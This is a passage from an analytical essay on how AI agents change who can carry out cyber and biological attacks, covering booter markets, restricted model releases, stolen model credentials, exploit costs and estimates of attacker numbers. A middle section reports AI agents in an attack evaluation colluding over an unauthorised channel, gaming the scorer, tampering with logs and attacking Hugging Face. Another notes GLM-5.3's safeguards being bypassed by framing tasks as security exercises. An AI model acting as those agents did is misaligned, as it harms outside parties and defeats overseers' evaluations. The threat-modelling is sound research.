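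An attacker who needs helpers has to find willing people, any of whom might back out or go to the police. Bostrom's five-person team needs five people who keep the same terrible intention for a year, but if agents can replace four of them, the attack needs only one such person. The experiments used cents and dice, so we can't infer from them how many people would refuse to help with a serious attack, but people are probably more reluctant when somebody could get badly hurt or go to prison.

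The effect on the person in charge is harder to apply to crime. Somebody who tells an agent to break into a company and steal its customer records can't claim that the instruction was vague. Deniability helps more when the goal is innocent and only the method is harmful. For example, a manager who asks an agent to find out what a competitor is planning might prefer not to know how it did so. Delegation may therefore do more to draw ordinary people into minor wrongdoing than to create determined attackers.

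### Attacks for hire

Paid denial-of-service attacks removed the need for skill well before AI did. A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Since the early 2010s, websites known as booters have sold such attacks to anyone who can fill in a form. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical price of $10 to $20 for a month of attacks strong enough to disconnect a home user.

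Booters had many customers. A leaked database from one service, vDOS, listed tens of thousands of users and more than 150,000 attacks, and another, Titaniumstresser, reportedly carried out 1.7 million. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes teenagers who disrupted online exams at school and players who knocked their opponents out of games. Police believe most users are minors, and many users wrongly think booters are legal. These customers weren't much like Amodei's disturbed loner. An earlier analysis cited by Collier and colleagues found that 98% of victims in the UK and 89% in the US were home users.

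On this evidence, a tool that replaces skill can bring in many new attackers, who are on average less malicious than the selection argument predicts. Far more people are willing to annoy a rival for ten minutes than to hurt a stranger. But minor attacks can lead to more serious involvement. Vu and colleagues note that many booter operators started as customers.

Booters also provide some of the best evidence on whether the authorities can change intent. Collier and colleagues analysed weekly attack counts from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for seasonal patterns and an upward trend. They found five periods when attacks fell significantly below the expected number, and each coincided with a well-known event.

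| Event | Date | Average fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closed its booter section | October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A UK court sentenced a man over vDOS | December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police shut down the booter Webstresser and arrested its alleged administrators | April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A US court sentenced an author of the Mirai attack software, around the time of other actions | October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
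| The FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests | December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

Closing many services or shopfronts at once reduced attacks for longer than closing one. Court cases had no consistent effect. Attacks did not fall significantly after a court sent the operator of Titaniumstresser to custody for two years in April 2017, but they did fall after a man later received a suspended sentence over vDOS. If users had been weighing the likely punishment, the harsher sentence should have had the larger effect.

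Collier and colleagues first identified falls in attacks and then looked for events that could explain them, so some of the matches could be coincidences. Differences between countries make this less likely. The Webstresser operation preceded clear falls in the US, Germany and Poland but no significant change in Russia, where users had less reason to fear arrest. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, presumably in revenge, since Dutch police had led the operation. The researchers remain cautious about cause and effect.

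The UK's National Crime Agency tried a gentler approach. From December 2017 to June 2018, it bought Google adverts warning young people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. According to Vu and colleagues, this cost only a few thousand pounds. Attacks on UK targets had been rising throughout 2017 but stopped rising during the campaign, while attacks on US targets rose faster than before. The comparison is fairly good because the adverts appeared only in the UK and users in the two countries share much of the same online culture.

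Booter users tell each other that the attacks do little harm and are practically legal. Collier and colleagues think the adverts worked by contradicting this just as newcomers were about to join, rather than by making people recalculate their chances of arrest. Growth resumed a few months after the campaign ended.

Later operations were larger but had a similarly short effect. In December 2022 police in several countries seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those working at the time. Global attacks fell by 20 to 40%, for at most about six weeks. More than half of the seized sites came back under new addresses, typically within a day, though they got 80 to 90% less traffic. A second round in May 2023 had almost no measurable effect. *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, also reports that attacks in some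 datasets later rose above their earlier level.

The National Crime Agency had also set up fake booters, which showed a warning to people who registered. These gave customers a reason to distrust every other service. Vu and colleagues found from online discussions that the whole campaign had changed how safe users felt and persuaded some operators to quit. Perceived risk is part of intent, so the campaign affected intent even though the attack counts recovered.

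Warnings might also discourage people who try an AI agent out of curiosity and don't think of themselves as criminals, but would probably do little to stop an extortionist, who already knows that extortion is illegal. Booter customers also had to find a website, which gave the police somewhere to put the warning.

### An attack that nobody ordered

In the cases so far, a person wanted the harm or at least profited from it. But in July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although no human had asked them to. OpenAI was using a set of challenges called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could carry out computer attacks. It ran the agents in test environments meant to isolate them from each other and from the outside world.

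About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, according to METR (2026), which investigated with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents developed a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days working together to make the automated scorer accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

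The attack grew out of these efforts to cheat. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked. Much of the activity on the message board concerned challenges that the agents considered impossible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%. Fortune describes the agents' behavior as an extended form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

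Threat models that begin with a malicious person can't account for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had the ability to attack it through their agents, but evidently didn't want to. Singer's formula multiplies capability by intent, so with zero intent it gives a threat of zero, even though the break-in happened.

One response is to count the agents as threat actors and ask about their intent. The definition partly fits them. They could gain a better score, and attempts took little effort. But they faced no risk of punishment, because nobody can arrest an agent, and the warnings and prosecutions that briefly discouraged booter users would not deter them. It is less clear that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents used the platform to learn about the scorer, and the damage was a side effect.

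The other response is to treat the break-in as an accident that the people running the agents were responsible for, much as a company is responsible for a chemical leak. An analyst would then ask what goal the agents had, whether they could reach it legitimately, and how well the test environment contained them. This seems more useful for predicting the next incident, because nobody has to settle what an agent wants. It also fits the delegation experiments, in which people set a goal and left a machine to work out the method. But somebody who turned a dial to "maximize profit" in those experiments could guess what would follow, whereas OpenAI was trying to measure its agents' abilities, not to cause a real attack.

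The agents were taking a test of their ability to attack computers, so attacking another computer was a smaller step for them than it would be for an agent that books travel or answers email. The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their evidence. One reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on LessWrong criticised the company for imposing very restrictive terms of access.

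The same discussion quotes the reasoning of one agent that decided not to take part. It had worked out what another agent was probably doing to Hugging Face and called it malicious. One person's refusal could end a conspiracy of five people, but in this case hundreds of other agents carried on.

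## Access to models, targets and money as limits on attack

An attacker may lack access to a capable model, a target or physical materials, and any one of these gaps can limit attacks on its own. Access and resources don't always go together. A company that checks its customers can turn away a rich gang, and a hobbyist with a free model may be unable to pay for the computing power to run it.

### Restricted release

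On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release, according to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026). The company considered it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. An exploit is software that uses a flaw in a system to do something the system's owner doesn't allow. Anthropic expected other models to catch up, so it gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

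Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. But these figures don't measure how many attacks were prevented, and an attacker needs only a few flaws that the defenders missed.

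Anthropic later began to restrict what most customers can do with its strongest public model, instead of who can use it. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). Fable is on general sale, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

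An attacker who wants the model's full abilities therefore has to defeat Fable's safeguards or obtain an approved organisation's access. A check on organisations probably stops a lone beginner, but it doesn't stop an employee of an approved one. Insiders were similarly the exception on RAND's OC scale. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI also makes organisations register before they can use its models with the strongest hacking abilities.

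Registration also keeps out some defenders. Open-source developers and small security teams may have no organisation that could pass a check, and some of them maintain software that much of the internet runs on. In August 2026, the journalists Baptista and Chen reported that the Chinese AI company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, had argued that these groups should have advanced tools for cyber-defence.

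### Stolen access

Criminals steal the credentials that paying customers use to reach AI models. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, this has become the sole aim of several groups. They often sell the credentials through brokers to resellers, who use each one until it stops working and then switch to another. The hacktivist who targeted European politics ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen credentials. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's credentials for about three weeks to attack other victims.

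When an attacker uses a stolen credential to run a model, the victim pays for the computing and the activity appears under the victim's name. If the AI company bans the account, the attacker can switch to another stolen one. But a stolen credential doesn't remove a model's safeguards, and it gives access to a restricted model only if it belongs to an approved user. Theft therefore helps attackers save money and hide much more than it helps them get the strongest models.

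The market for model access isn't reliable either. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude but connected customers to a different model, and it stole their credentials to resell.

The Russian-speaking attacker who switched targets from hotel-booking platforms to AI companies wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways to reach it, and all of them failed, though the attempts produced working credentials for models already on sale.

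Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's report involved Fable or Mythos models. It was illicit distillation, which means training another model on a model's output to copy its abilities. This suggests the restrictions worked, but Anthropic can report only what it detects, and the first Fable model had been on general sale for less than three months when the reporting period ended in August.

### How long a restriction can hold

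One developer's restriction protects people only until another developer publishes a comparable model. When a developer publishes an open-weight model's weights, the files that make up the model, anyone can download, run and alter it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that developers then permanently lose the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can often reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

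Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access under controlled conditions. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes a comparison in which the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

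Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but independent researchers met no refusals when they used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox in an experiment, whichever company hosted the model (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). They had described the task as a security exercise, which a real attacker could also do.

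Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open-weight model's score on a general index. The research group Epoch AI uses its own index of general capability. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured hacking ability directly, CAISI in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

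| Estimate | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the overall leader | General | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the US leader | General | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | The most capable since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
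| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |

For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. Its two kinds of test still produce different estimates. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks but nearly seven months behind on long attacks against simulated networks. The long attacks are closer to what an unskilled attacker would want an agent to do, but AISI has less confidence in the estimate for them because it comes from fewer tests.

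GLM-5.3 took about as long to approach Mythos Preview as these estimates suggest. If the pattern continues, restricting a model gives defenders a few months. The length of that period depends on the capable developer most willing to publish, so the company restricting its model has little control over it. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company that keeps a model private for longer can use it to repair software before anyone else has a comparable model.

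Developers can also publish a model with less hacking ability. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous version's 33%. Removing knowledge from a model should be harder to reverse than training it to refuse, since a user would have to teach the model what it had missed. But a model that is good at programming and reasoning can evidently work out much of it.

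Restricting Mythos Preview kept only part of its ability from attackers. Anthropic found that its public models, with their safeguards switched off, could also build exploits for recently repaired software, though fewer than Mythos Preview could. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that human researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such a model. The restriction mainly kept the work slower and more expensive for people outside the programme.

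By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to Blanco. If a lack of good models had been the only thing holding attackers back, the release should have led to a wave of attacks. But a month is a short time to plan and carry out a serious attack, and victims may not be able to tell which model an attacker used. An attacker who runs the model on their own machine also leaves no record with an AI company.

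By the end of October, Lambert (2026), a defender of open-weight models, was less sure of his position. He wrote *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that people had started to call "Black October", which he saw as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. But disclosures are not attacks, and they also rise when defenders get better at finding flaws.

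A single model might change little at first for another reason. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, which includes people who sell access to victims and people who move the money. A gang that gets help with only one task is soon limited by another. Saxe expects private agents to matter because they can help with many tasks at once. If he is right, analysts who relax one constraint at a time will underestimate the agents' effect.

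### Computing in place of hackers

In January 2026 the security researcher Sean Heelan predicted in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that the main limit on attacking groups' ability to develop exploits and break into networks would soon be how many tokens they can process over time, "and not the number of hackers they employ". Tokens are the small units of text that models process, and AI companies charge by the token.

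He based this partly on an experiment with agents that ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He asked them to write exploits for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript code. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios with different combinations of defences and goals. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four.

Most of the challenges took an agent less than an hour. Heelan allowed 30 million tokens for each run, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 a little over three hours and 50 million tokens. The successful run cost about $50, or $150 including the others he ran alongside it. As he made the challenges harder, using more tokens kept producing solutions, and his budget ran out before the models reached their limit.

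Money can replace hackers in this way only if an agent can search for a solution without human help and check quickly and accurately whether it has found one. Writing exploits meets both conditions, because an exploit either performs the forbidden action or fails.

Other parts of an attack, such as moving through a victim's network and stealing data, are harder to automate. An agent can fail repeatedly on its own copy of a program without anyone noticing, but one wrong action inside the victim's network can reveal the whole operation. Heelan thinks his experiment provides less information about this kind of work. He suggested watching for companies that sell agents to run other firms' live computer systems, since those agents also have to avoid mistakes they can't undo.

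QuickJS is also at least ten times simpler than the equivalent parts of Chrome and Firefox, and the agents relied on known gaps in its defences. Later experiments partly answer this objection. Ament and colleagues had GLM-5.3 attack all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The model started from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, and built web pages that could read a file from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against every version, for about $1,000 in computing each time.

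The same method failed against Chrome, although the researchers spent around $100,000. They think better instructions or a stronger model might have succeeded, but the result shows that attackers can't yet assume they can break every target by spending enough money.

### Targets that nobody had time to attack

Before agents, good hackers had to choose what to work on, and most software wasn't worth their time. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Thomas Ptacek describes experts who learned odd details, such as how a computer draws fonts, because this helped them break into browsers. Browsers were valuable targets and brought prestige. Routers, printers and databases attracted much less attention, even though regional banks and hospitals depend on them. A criminal who broke into one of these systems might collect a ransom, but an expert could earn more from a browser.

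He argues that agents end this protection because attackers can aim at everything instead of choosing targets. A researcher at Anthropic had already used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 500 serious flaws that people then confirmed, with a process simple enough to write in 15 minutes. Many of the neglected devices are also hard to repair. Browsers update themselves, but somebody may have to drive to a hospital to update a machine there.

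Some of the experts Ptacek consulted doubted it would be so easy. One expected layers of defence to make exploits difficult even when agents can easily find flaws. Another pointed out that many of the best techniques are not written down anywhere, so models may not have learned them. Both objections concern well-protected software and apply much less to neglected devices such as printers.

*Offense at Scale*, by the security company Irregular, calls the old protection "attacker scarcity" and argues that it kept small firms fairly safe whether or not their defences were good. Irregular tests what AI models can do in attacks, so it benefits from concern about them, but the argument doesn't depend on Irregular's test results.

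The 2016 breach of Uber shows how many opportunities attackers used to leave unused. The two criminals ranked the companies they had stolen logins for by website popularity, and Uber came first. Sanabria calculates that they had not used 99.997% of the working logins when police arrested them. He concludes that there were too few attackers for the number of easy targets.

The criminals already had the logins, so they were limited by labour. The Cairn user paid roughly $4 per target in 2026, and at that price agents could have tried all 100,000 logins for about $400,000. That was probably more than the two could have paid at the start, but they could have begun with a few hundred logins and used the proceeds to pay for the rest. Turning that many break-ins into money would still have taken work, and so many victims would have attracted a lot of police attention.

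### Reaching a particular target

Access to the target matters most when an attacker wants a particular target. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). A Futurism report on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

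A group with state support, which presumably had skilled hackers and certainly had a strong motive, still needed months to get close enough to steal the money. Better exploits alone might not have shortened this much, because the group had to deceive people, who take time to answer messages and attend interviews. An amateur with an equally good agent could struggle to keep up such a deception, but that may soon change, since the studio behind the fake dating apps already left most of its deception to Claude.

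The security executive Ori Segal argued that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element in the theft and that the other steps didn't need AI (The Jerusalem Post, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, November 2026). When a company gives an agent permission to use its systems, an attacker who can control the agent no longer has to break into those systems separately. Wider use of agents could therefore make targets easier to reach, even if attackers' models don't improve.

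One large theft is weak evidence about the trend. Lambert notes that the cryptocurrency industry has such a long history of thefts that it isn't the best place to look for new harm from AI. The theft is better evidence that a large sum of money can justify months of work to gain access.

### Access to materials

A biological attack needs physical materials, and the manufacture of DNA is one point where access to them can be controlled. Many companies that make DNA to order compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. An agent may be able to design an experiment and fill in the order form, but the company can still refuse to send the DNA.

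Control over materials could last much longer than control over models, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, every attacker has permanent access to a copy. A company that supplies DNA to one customer by mistake hasn't supplied everyone else, and it can improve its checks before the next order.

Order screening has gaps, because some companies don't do it and many countries don't require it. It also does less to stop people who already work with dangerous materials, such as Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax attacks. The laboratory trial with 153 novices didn't measure how much of an obstacle getting materials would be, because the researchers supplied an inventory for participants to choose from.

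### Rich attackers and lone ones

If computing power replaces hackers, the groups that can afford the most of it should gain the most. States and large gangs would then increase their advantage, and lone attackers would benefit less from no longer needing skill than it first appears. How much less depends on whether an attacker wants to reach more victims or harder targets.

Almost anyone can already afford to attack easy targets. RAND's agent solved its challenges for less than $20 in total, and the Cairn user paid about $50 for each successful break-in. At $50 each, an OC3 group with $1 million could afford 20,000 break-ins and do far more damage than an amateur at the OC1 level, whose budget is at most $1,000. But the amateur could still afford up to 20 break-ins, and so has become a capable actor.

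The Firefox experiment is less favourable to amateurs. Each successful attack cost about $1,000, but Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total, including on a realistic test environment and early trials. An OC1 attacker could pay for one attack, but neither an OC1 attacker nor an OC2 attacker, with up to $10,000, could pay for the preparation. An OC3 group could. A real attacker might need less than the researchers spent, and the barrier would largely disappear if somebody shared or sold a finished setup, as happened with scaffolds.

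Extra money also becomes less useful against a single hard target. In AISI's earlier tests, each doubling of computing improved an agent's performance by about the same amount. Suppose a doubling takes an agent two steps further into a network. A group that spends 1,000 times as much as a lone attacker can pay for about ten more doublings, which take its agent about 20 steps further. Those steps could decide whether an attack succeeds, but they are a modest return on 1,000 times the money. The same money would buy 1,000 times as many attempts if the group spread it over separate targets.

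The price of a given ability also falls quickly. AISI compared the cost of tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, could both solve every time. The average cost per task fell by about 98%, from $12.50 with Opus 4.5 to $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A lone attacker who can't afford an attack this year may be able to afford it next year, if defenders haven't fixed the flaw by then. Attackers who use stolen credentials can avoid the cost altogether for a while.

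Money therefore gives rich attackers their clearest advantage against the hardest targets and in the first months after an ability appears. It doesn't reverse the increase in capable actors that cheap computing brings, because most rich groups were already capable. Extra computing lets those groups carry out more attacks.

Defenders could change this by making ordinary targets more expensive to attack. If the cost of a typical break-in rose from $50 to $50,000, most lone attackers would have to stop, but a state could continue. Mozilla and Google have started to release browser updates every week, which leaves attackers less time to exploit a flaw after its fix is published. But Ament and colleagues doubt that weekly updates are fast enough, because GLM-5.3's fastest successful attack on Firefox took 12 hours.

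## How many people could carry out an attack

The number of people who could carry out an attack can be much larger than the number who will, and estimates often mix the two up. For example, an amateur who can afford 20 break-ins at $50 each could carry out an attack but may never attempt one.

### Three counts

Only some capable actors are willing to try an attack. Fewer still try in a given year, because a willing person may be waiting for a better opportunity or may never get round to it. Records of attacks don't exactly match any of these counts, because the records include people who tried with no realistic chance of success and leave out attackers nobody noticed.

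Suppose 5,000 people could break into a certain kind of hospital system and five of them do so in a year. A warning that hospitals face 5,000 attackers would overstate the number a thousandfold. An analyst who concludes from the five attackers that hardly anyone has the ability makes the opposite mistake, and won't be prepared if the other 4,995 change their minds. Some estimates could also count intent twice. If an analyst multiplies the five known attackers by the share of people who intend harm, the result is far too low, because all five have already shown intent.

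Counts of "actors" are also hard to interpret, because an actor can be a person, a gang or just a name. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) says that S-RM, a company that helps victims respond to attacks, dealt with 67 distinct ransomware groups in 2025, up 16% from 58 the year before. The number of people in those groups could have risen or fallen. According to figures collected by Murray and colleagues, the gang LockBit had about 190 affiliates before police disrupted it in February 2024. Afterwards, the number of groups publicly listing victims rose from 43 to 68. When a large gang breaks up, its affiliates can carry on under several new names, so the number of groups can rise even if no new criminals join.

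### An invented population

The numbers in this example are invented. A country has 10 million people, and 0.1% of them have the skill to carry out a certain attack. Half of those 10,000 people also have access to what they need, which makes 5,000 capable actors. If 0.1% of the capable actors intend harm, five people are both capable and willing. We assume for now that each of them attacks within the year.

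A chatbot that teaches people to do the work themselves might raise the skilled share of the population to 0.3%. With the same rates of access and intent, there would be 15,000 capable actors and 15 attackers. If an agent does the work for people instead, and 20% of the population can operate it and half of those people have access, there would be a million capable actors and 1,000 attackers.

That figure of 1,000 assumes that the 995,000 newcomers are as likely to intend harm as the original 5,000. They may be less likely, or more likely if training previously kept out people with bad intentions. The table shows the results if their rate of harmful intent is ten times lower, if it is ten times higher, and if it is the same but access is scarce.

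| Situation | Can do the work | Capable actors | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5 |
| Information uplift | 30,000 | 15,000 | 15 |
| Execution uplift, same intent rate (0.1%) | 2 million | 1 million | 1,000 |
| Execution uplift, newcomers' intent rate 0.01% | 2 million | 1 million | About 105 |
| Execution uplift, newcomers' intent rate 1% | 2 million | 1 million | About 9,955 |
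| Execution uplift, same intent rate, only 1% have access | 2 million | 20,000 | 20 |

The last row treats the original experts like everyone else. If they can still manage without the agent, the total is about 25.

The estimate will be wrong if the assumed share of people who can operate the agent is wrong, but the true share can't be more than five times the assumed 20%. Changing the newcomers' intent rate moves the estimate from about 105 attackers to nearly 10,000, and changing access moves it from 1,000 down to 20. Most of the uncertainty has therefore moved from skill to intent and access.

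Intent is also harder to measure. Researchers can give novices an agent and count how many complete a task, but they have no comparable test of who would commit a crime. If 10,000 people answered a survey honestly, about 100 would admit to harmful intentions if the true rate were 1%, ten if it were 0.1%, and one if it were 0.01%. But people planning a crime have good reason to lie, and about nine people answering yes as a joke would make a rate of 0.01% look like 0.1%. Access is easier to observe, but it can change within a day when a developer publishes or restricts a model.

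The example also leaves out differences between attacks. An agent that lets 20% of people break into a neglected website may let almost none of them break into a bank, so an estimate of capable actors is of little use unless it is for a specific attack. The assumption that every willing person attacks within the year is probably too strong. If only one in five does, there would be 200 attackers rather than 1,000.

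### Counting ransomware gangs

The risk models by Murray and colleagues, led by researchers at SaferAI, include some of the most detailed published estimates of how AI changes the number of attackers. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, in which gangs extort money from companies with 75 to 250 employees. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts for this, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, each instructed to answer as one of five imaginary specialists. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

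The researchers' starting figure for the scenario with human experts is ten actors, each a gang of about ten people. They reached it in five steps:

1. They assumed that the three largest ransomware services had 150 affiliates each and five others had 50 each, which makes 700.
2. They took about a third of these, or roughly 200, to be OC3 groups of about ten people. The other 500 were individuals or pairs.
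3. They assumed that 40% of the 200 groups attack companies of the right size, which leaves 80.
4. They assumed that 40% of those groups both steal and encrypt data, which leaves 32.
5. They multiplied by the 29% of attacks that begin with the type of break-in in the scenario, which leaves about ten.

The same calculation could give 10, 200 or 700 as the number of ransomware actors before AI. Counting people instead of groups gives about 3,000. The scenario starts from 10 actors, with a plausible range of 1 to 40, although the experts themselves talked about an initial 200.

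Most of these steps are assumptions, but the researchers checked the result against an estimate of total ransom payments. The ten gangs contain about 100 people and would collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If all 3,000 people did equally well, they would collect about $600 million, not far from the $813 million that Chainalysis then estimated for 2024. The check makes the overall scale plausible, but 300 people each earning ten times as much would produce the same total.

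The later steps have a more serious problem, because they apply shares of attacks to numbers of gangs. Even if only 29% of attacks begin with a certain kind of break-in, every gang might use it some of the time. One argument in the experts' discussion was that more of the 200 existing groups might turn to smaller companies or start using both forms of extortion. If all of them did, the number of actors in the scenario would rise from 10 to 200 without any new attackers.

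The simulated experts also estimated the number of actors in this scenario. Their most likely figure rose from the baseline of 10 to about 12 with the best AI of October 2025, and to about 18 with an AI that could do every task in the two benchmarks the researchers used. The ranges were wide, from about 4 to 58 in the first case and 5 to 64 in the second. The human experts expected AI to increase the total risk much more, in some cases by over ten times as much. For quantities such as the number of actors, the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower than the humans', so 12 and 18 may well be too low.

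The human experts disagreed about whether a lack of technical skill or the difficulty of joining a gang kept more people out of ransomware. The simulated experts raised other obstacles, including the need for about $1 million, criminal contacts, a coordinated team, and enough operational security to sustain a long campaign. They mostly agreed that weak AI would add few attackers, but their predictions for the strongest AI ranged from a modest effect to a transformation in who could attack. Because the simulated experts were all the same model, this range is better evidence of what arguments can be made than of how likely each is to be right.

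Some of these obstacles come from how the scenario defines an actor. An OC3 gang has ten professionals and up to $1 million by definition, so people who lack money or colleagues will always be excluded from that category. If one person with an agent carried out the same attack, the number of OC3 actors would not change. The researchers also left out combinations they considered unrealistic, such as amateurs who attack critical infrastructure, so their models are better suited to estimating growth among familiar kinds of attacker than to finding new ones.

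The models are some evidence that the newcomers would mostly attack weaker targets. In the ransomware scenarios, the number of actors increased with AI for small companies but hardly at all for companies with revenues of $250 million to $1 billion. This would be expected if agents help people against ordinary defences but not yet against good ones. But in two similar infrastructure scenarios, the number of state-level attackers rose more for large facilities than for small ones. Simulated experts supplied the estimates with AI for the large companies and for both kinds of facility. They sometimes gave a narrower range than the baseline, which lowered the average for no good reason. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

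The estimates are also out of date. In October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve 55% of the tasks in one benchmark, and the best result the researchers had for the other was 12.5%, from an agent running OpenAI's o3. Since then, models have broken into AISI's hardened network without human help. The estimates for an AI that solves every task are probably closer to today's situation, although the experts were guessing about a system none of them had seen.

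### Counting people who could make a pandemic virus

Biology has a much larger estimate, but of a different kind. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) estimates that "perhaps 30,000" people with doctorates could follow the simplest instructions for assembling a virus. Esvelt, a biotechnologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, started with the roughly 2,500 virology doctorates that US universities had awarded over 20 years and added at least three times as many scientists from larger fields, such as bioengineering, who also work with viruses. That makes 10,000 people. The United States trains about a third of such scientists, so the worldwide total is 30,000.

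These people have the skill to make a virus, but that alone is not enough to cause a pandemic. Esvelt wrote that nobody yet knew of a credible candidate for starting a new one. In testimony to the US Congress the year before, Esvelt (2021) had for the same reason put the number of actors with access to such a weapon at zero "as far as we know", but expected thousands in the near future. On his account, the number could rise that far as soon as somebody identified a suitable virus and published its genetic sequence, without anyone learning a new skill.

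If he is right, lack of access is the main limit on these 30,000 people, so controlling access should matter a great deal. He estimates that secure, universal screening of DNA orders could reduce unauthorised access by more than a hundredfold. If that reduction applied evenly across the group, fewer than 300 could still get what they needed. The effect would probably be uneven, though, because some of them already work in laboratories that have legitimate reasons to order dangerous material.

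The estimate of 30,000 could be too high or too low. Many people who earned a doctorate 20 years ago have left laboratory work or never did this kind, while some technicians and students without doctorates may be capable. A more basic objection is that written instructions don't give people the hands-on skill that laboratory work requires. Esvelt replies that people who write such instructions deliberately try to make that skill unnecessary, and that the record suggests they succeed. The typical advance takes about a year to spread from a leading laboratory to others, five years to reach undergraduates, and 12 or 13 years to reach high-school students. But these figures are averages across many techniques, so they don't show how hard a particular virus is. Only nine of the 153 novices in the laboratory trial completed the core tasks. The novices had no instructions and no doctorates, so the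 result doesn't contradict Esvelt's figure, but it suggests that the skill is still rare outside the group he counted.

Esvelt also disagrees with biologists who doubt that people could match nature's ability to produce new pathogens. He thinks their view may have been right a decade earlier but had become "tenuous at best". Part of his evidence is his own discovery in 2013 of a way to spread genetic changes through entire wild species, which showed that one researcher could now create something that spreads by itself. The discovery supports his general point about biotechnology more than it supports any particular estimate of how many people could carry out an attack.

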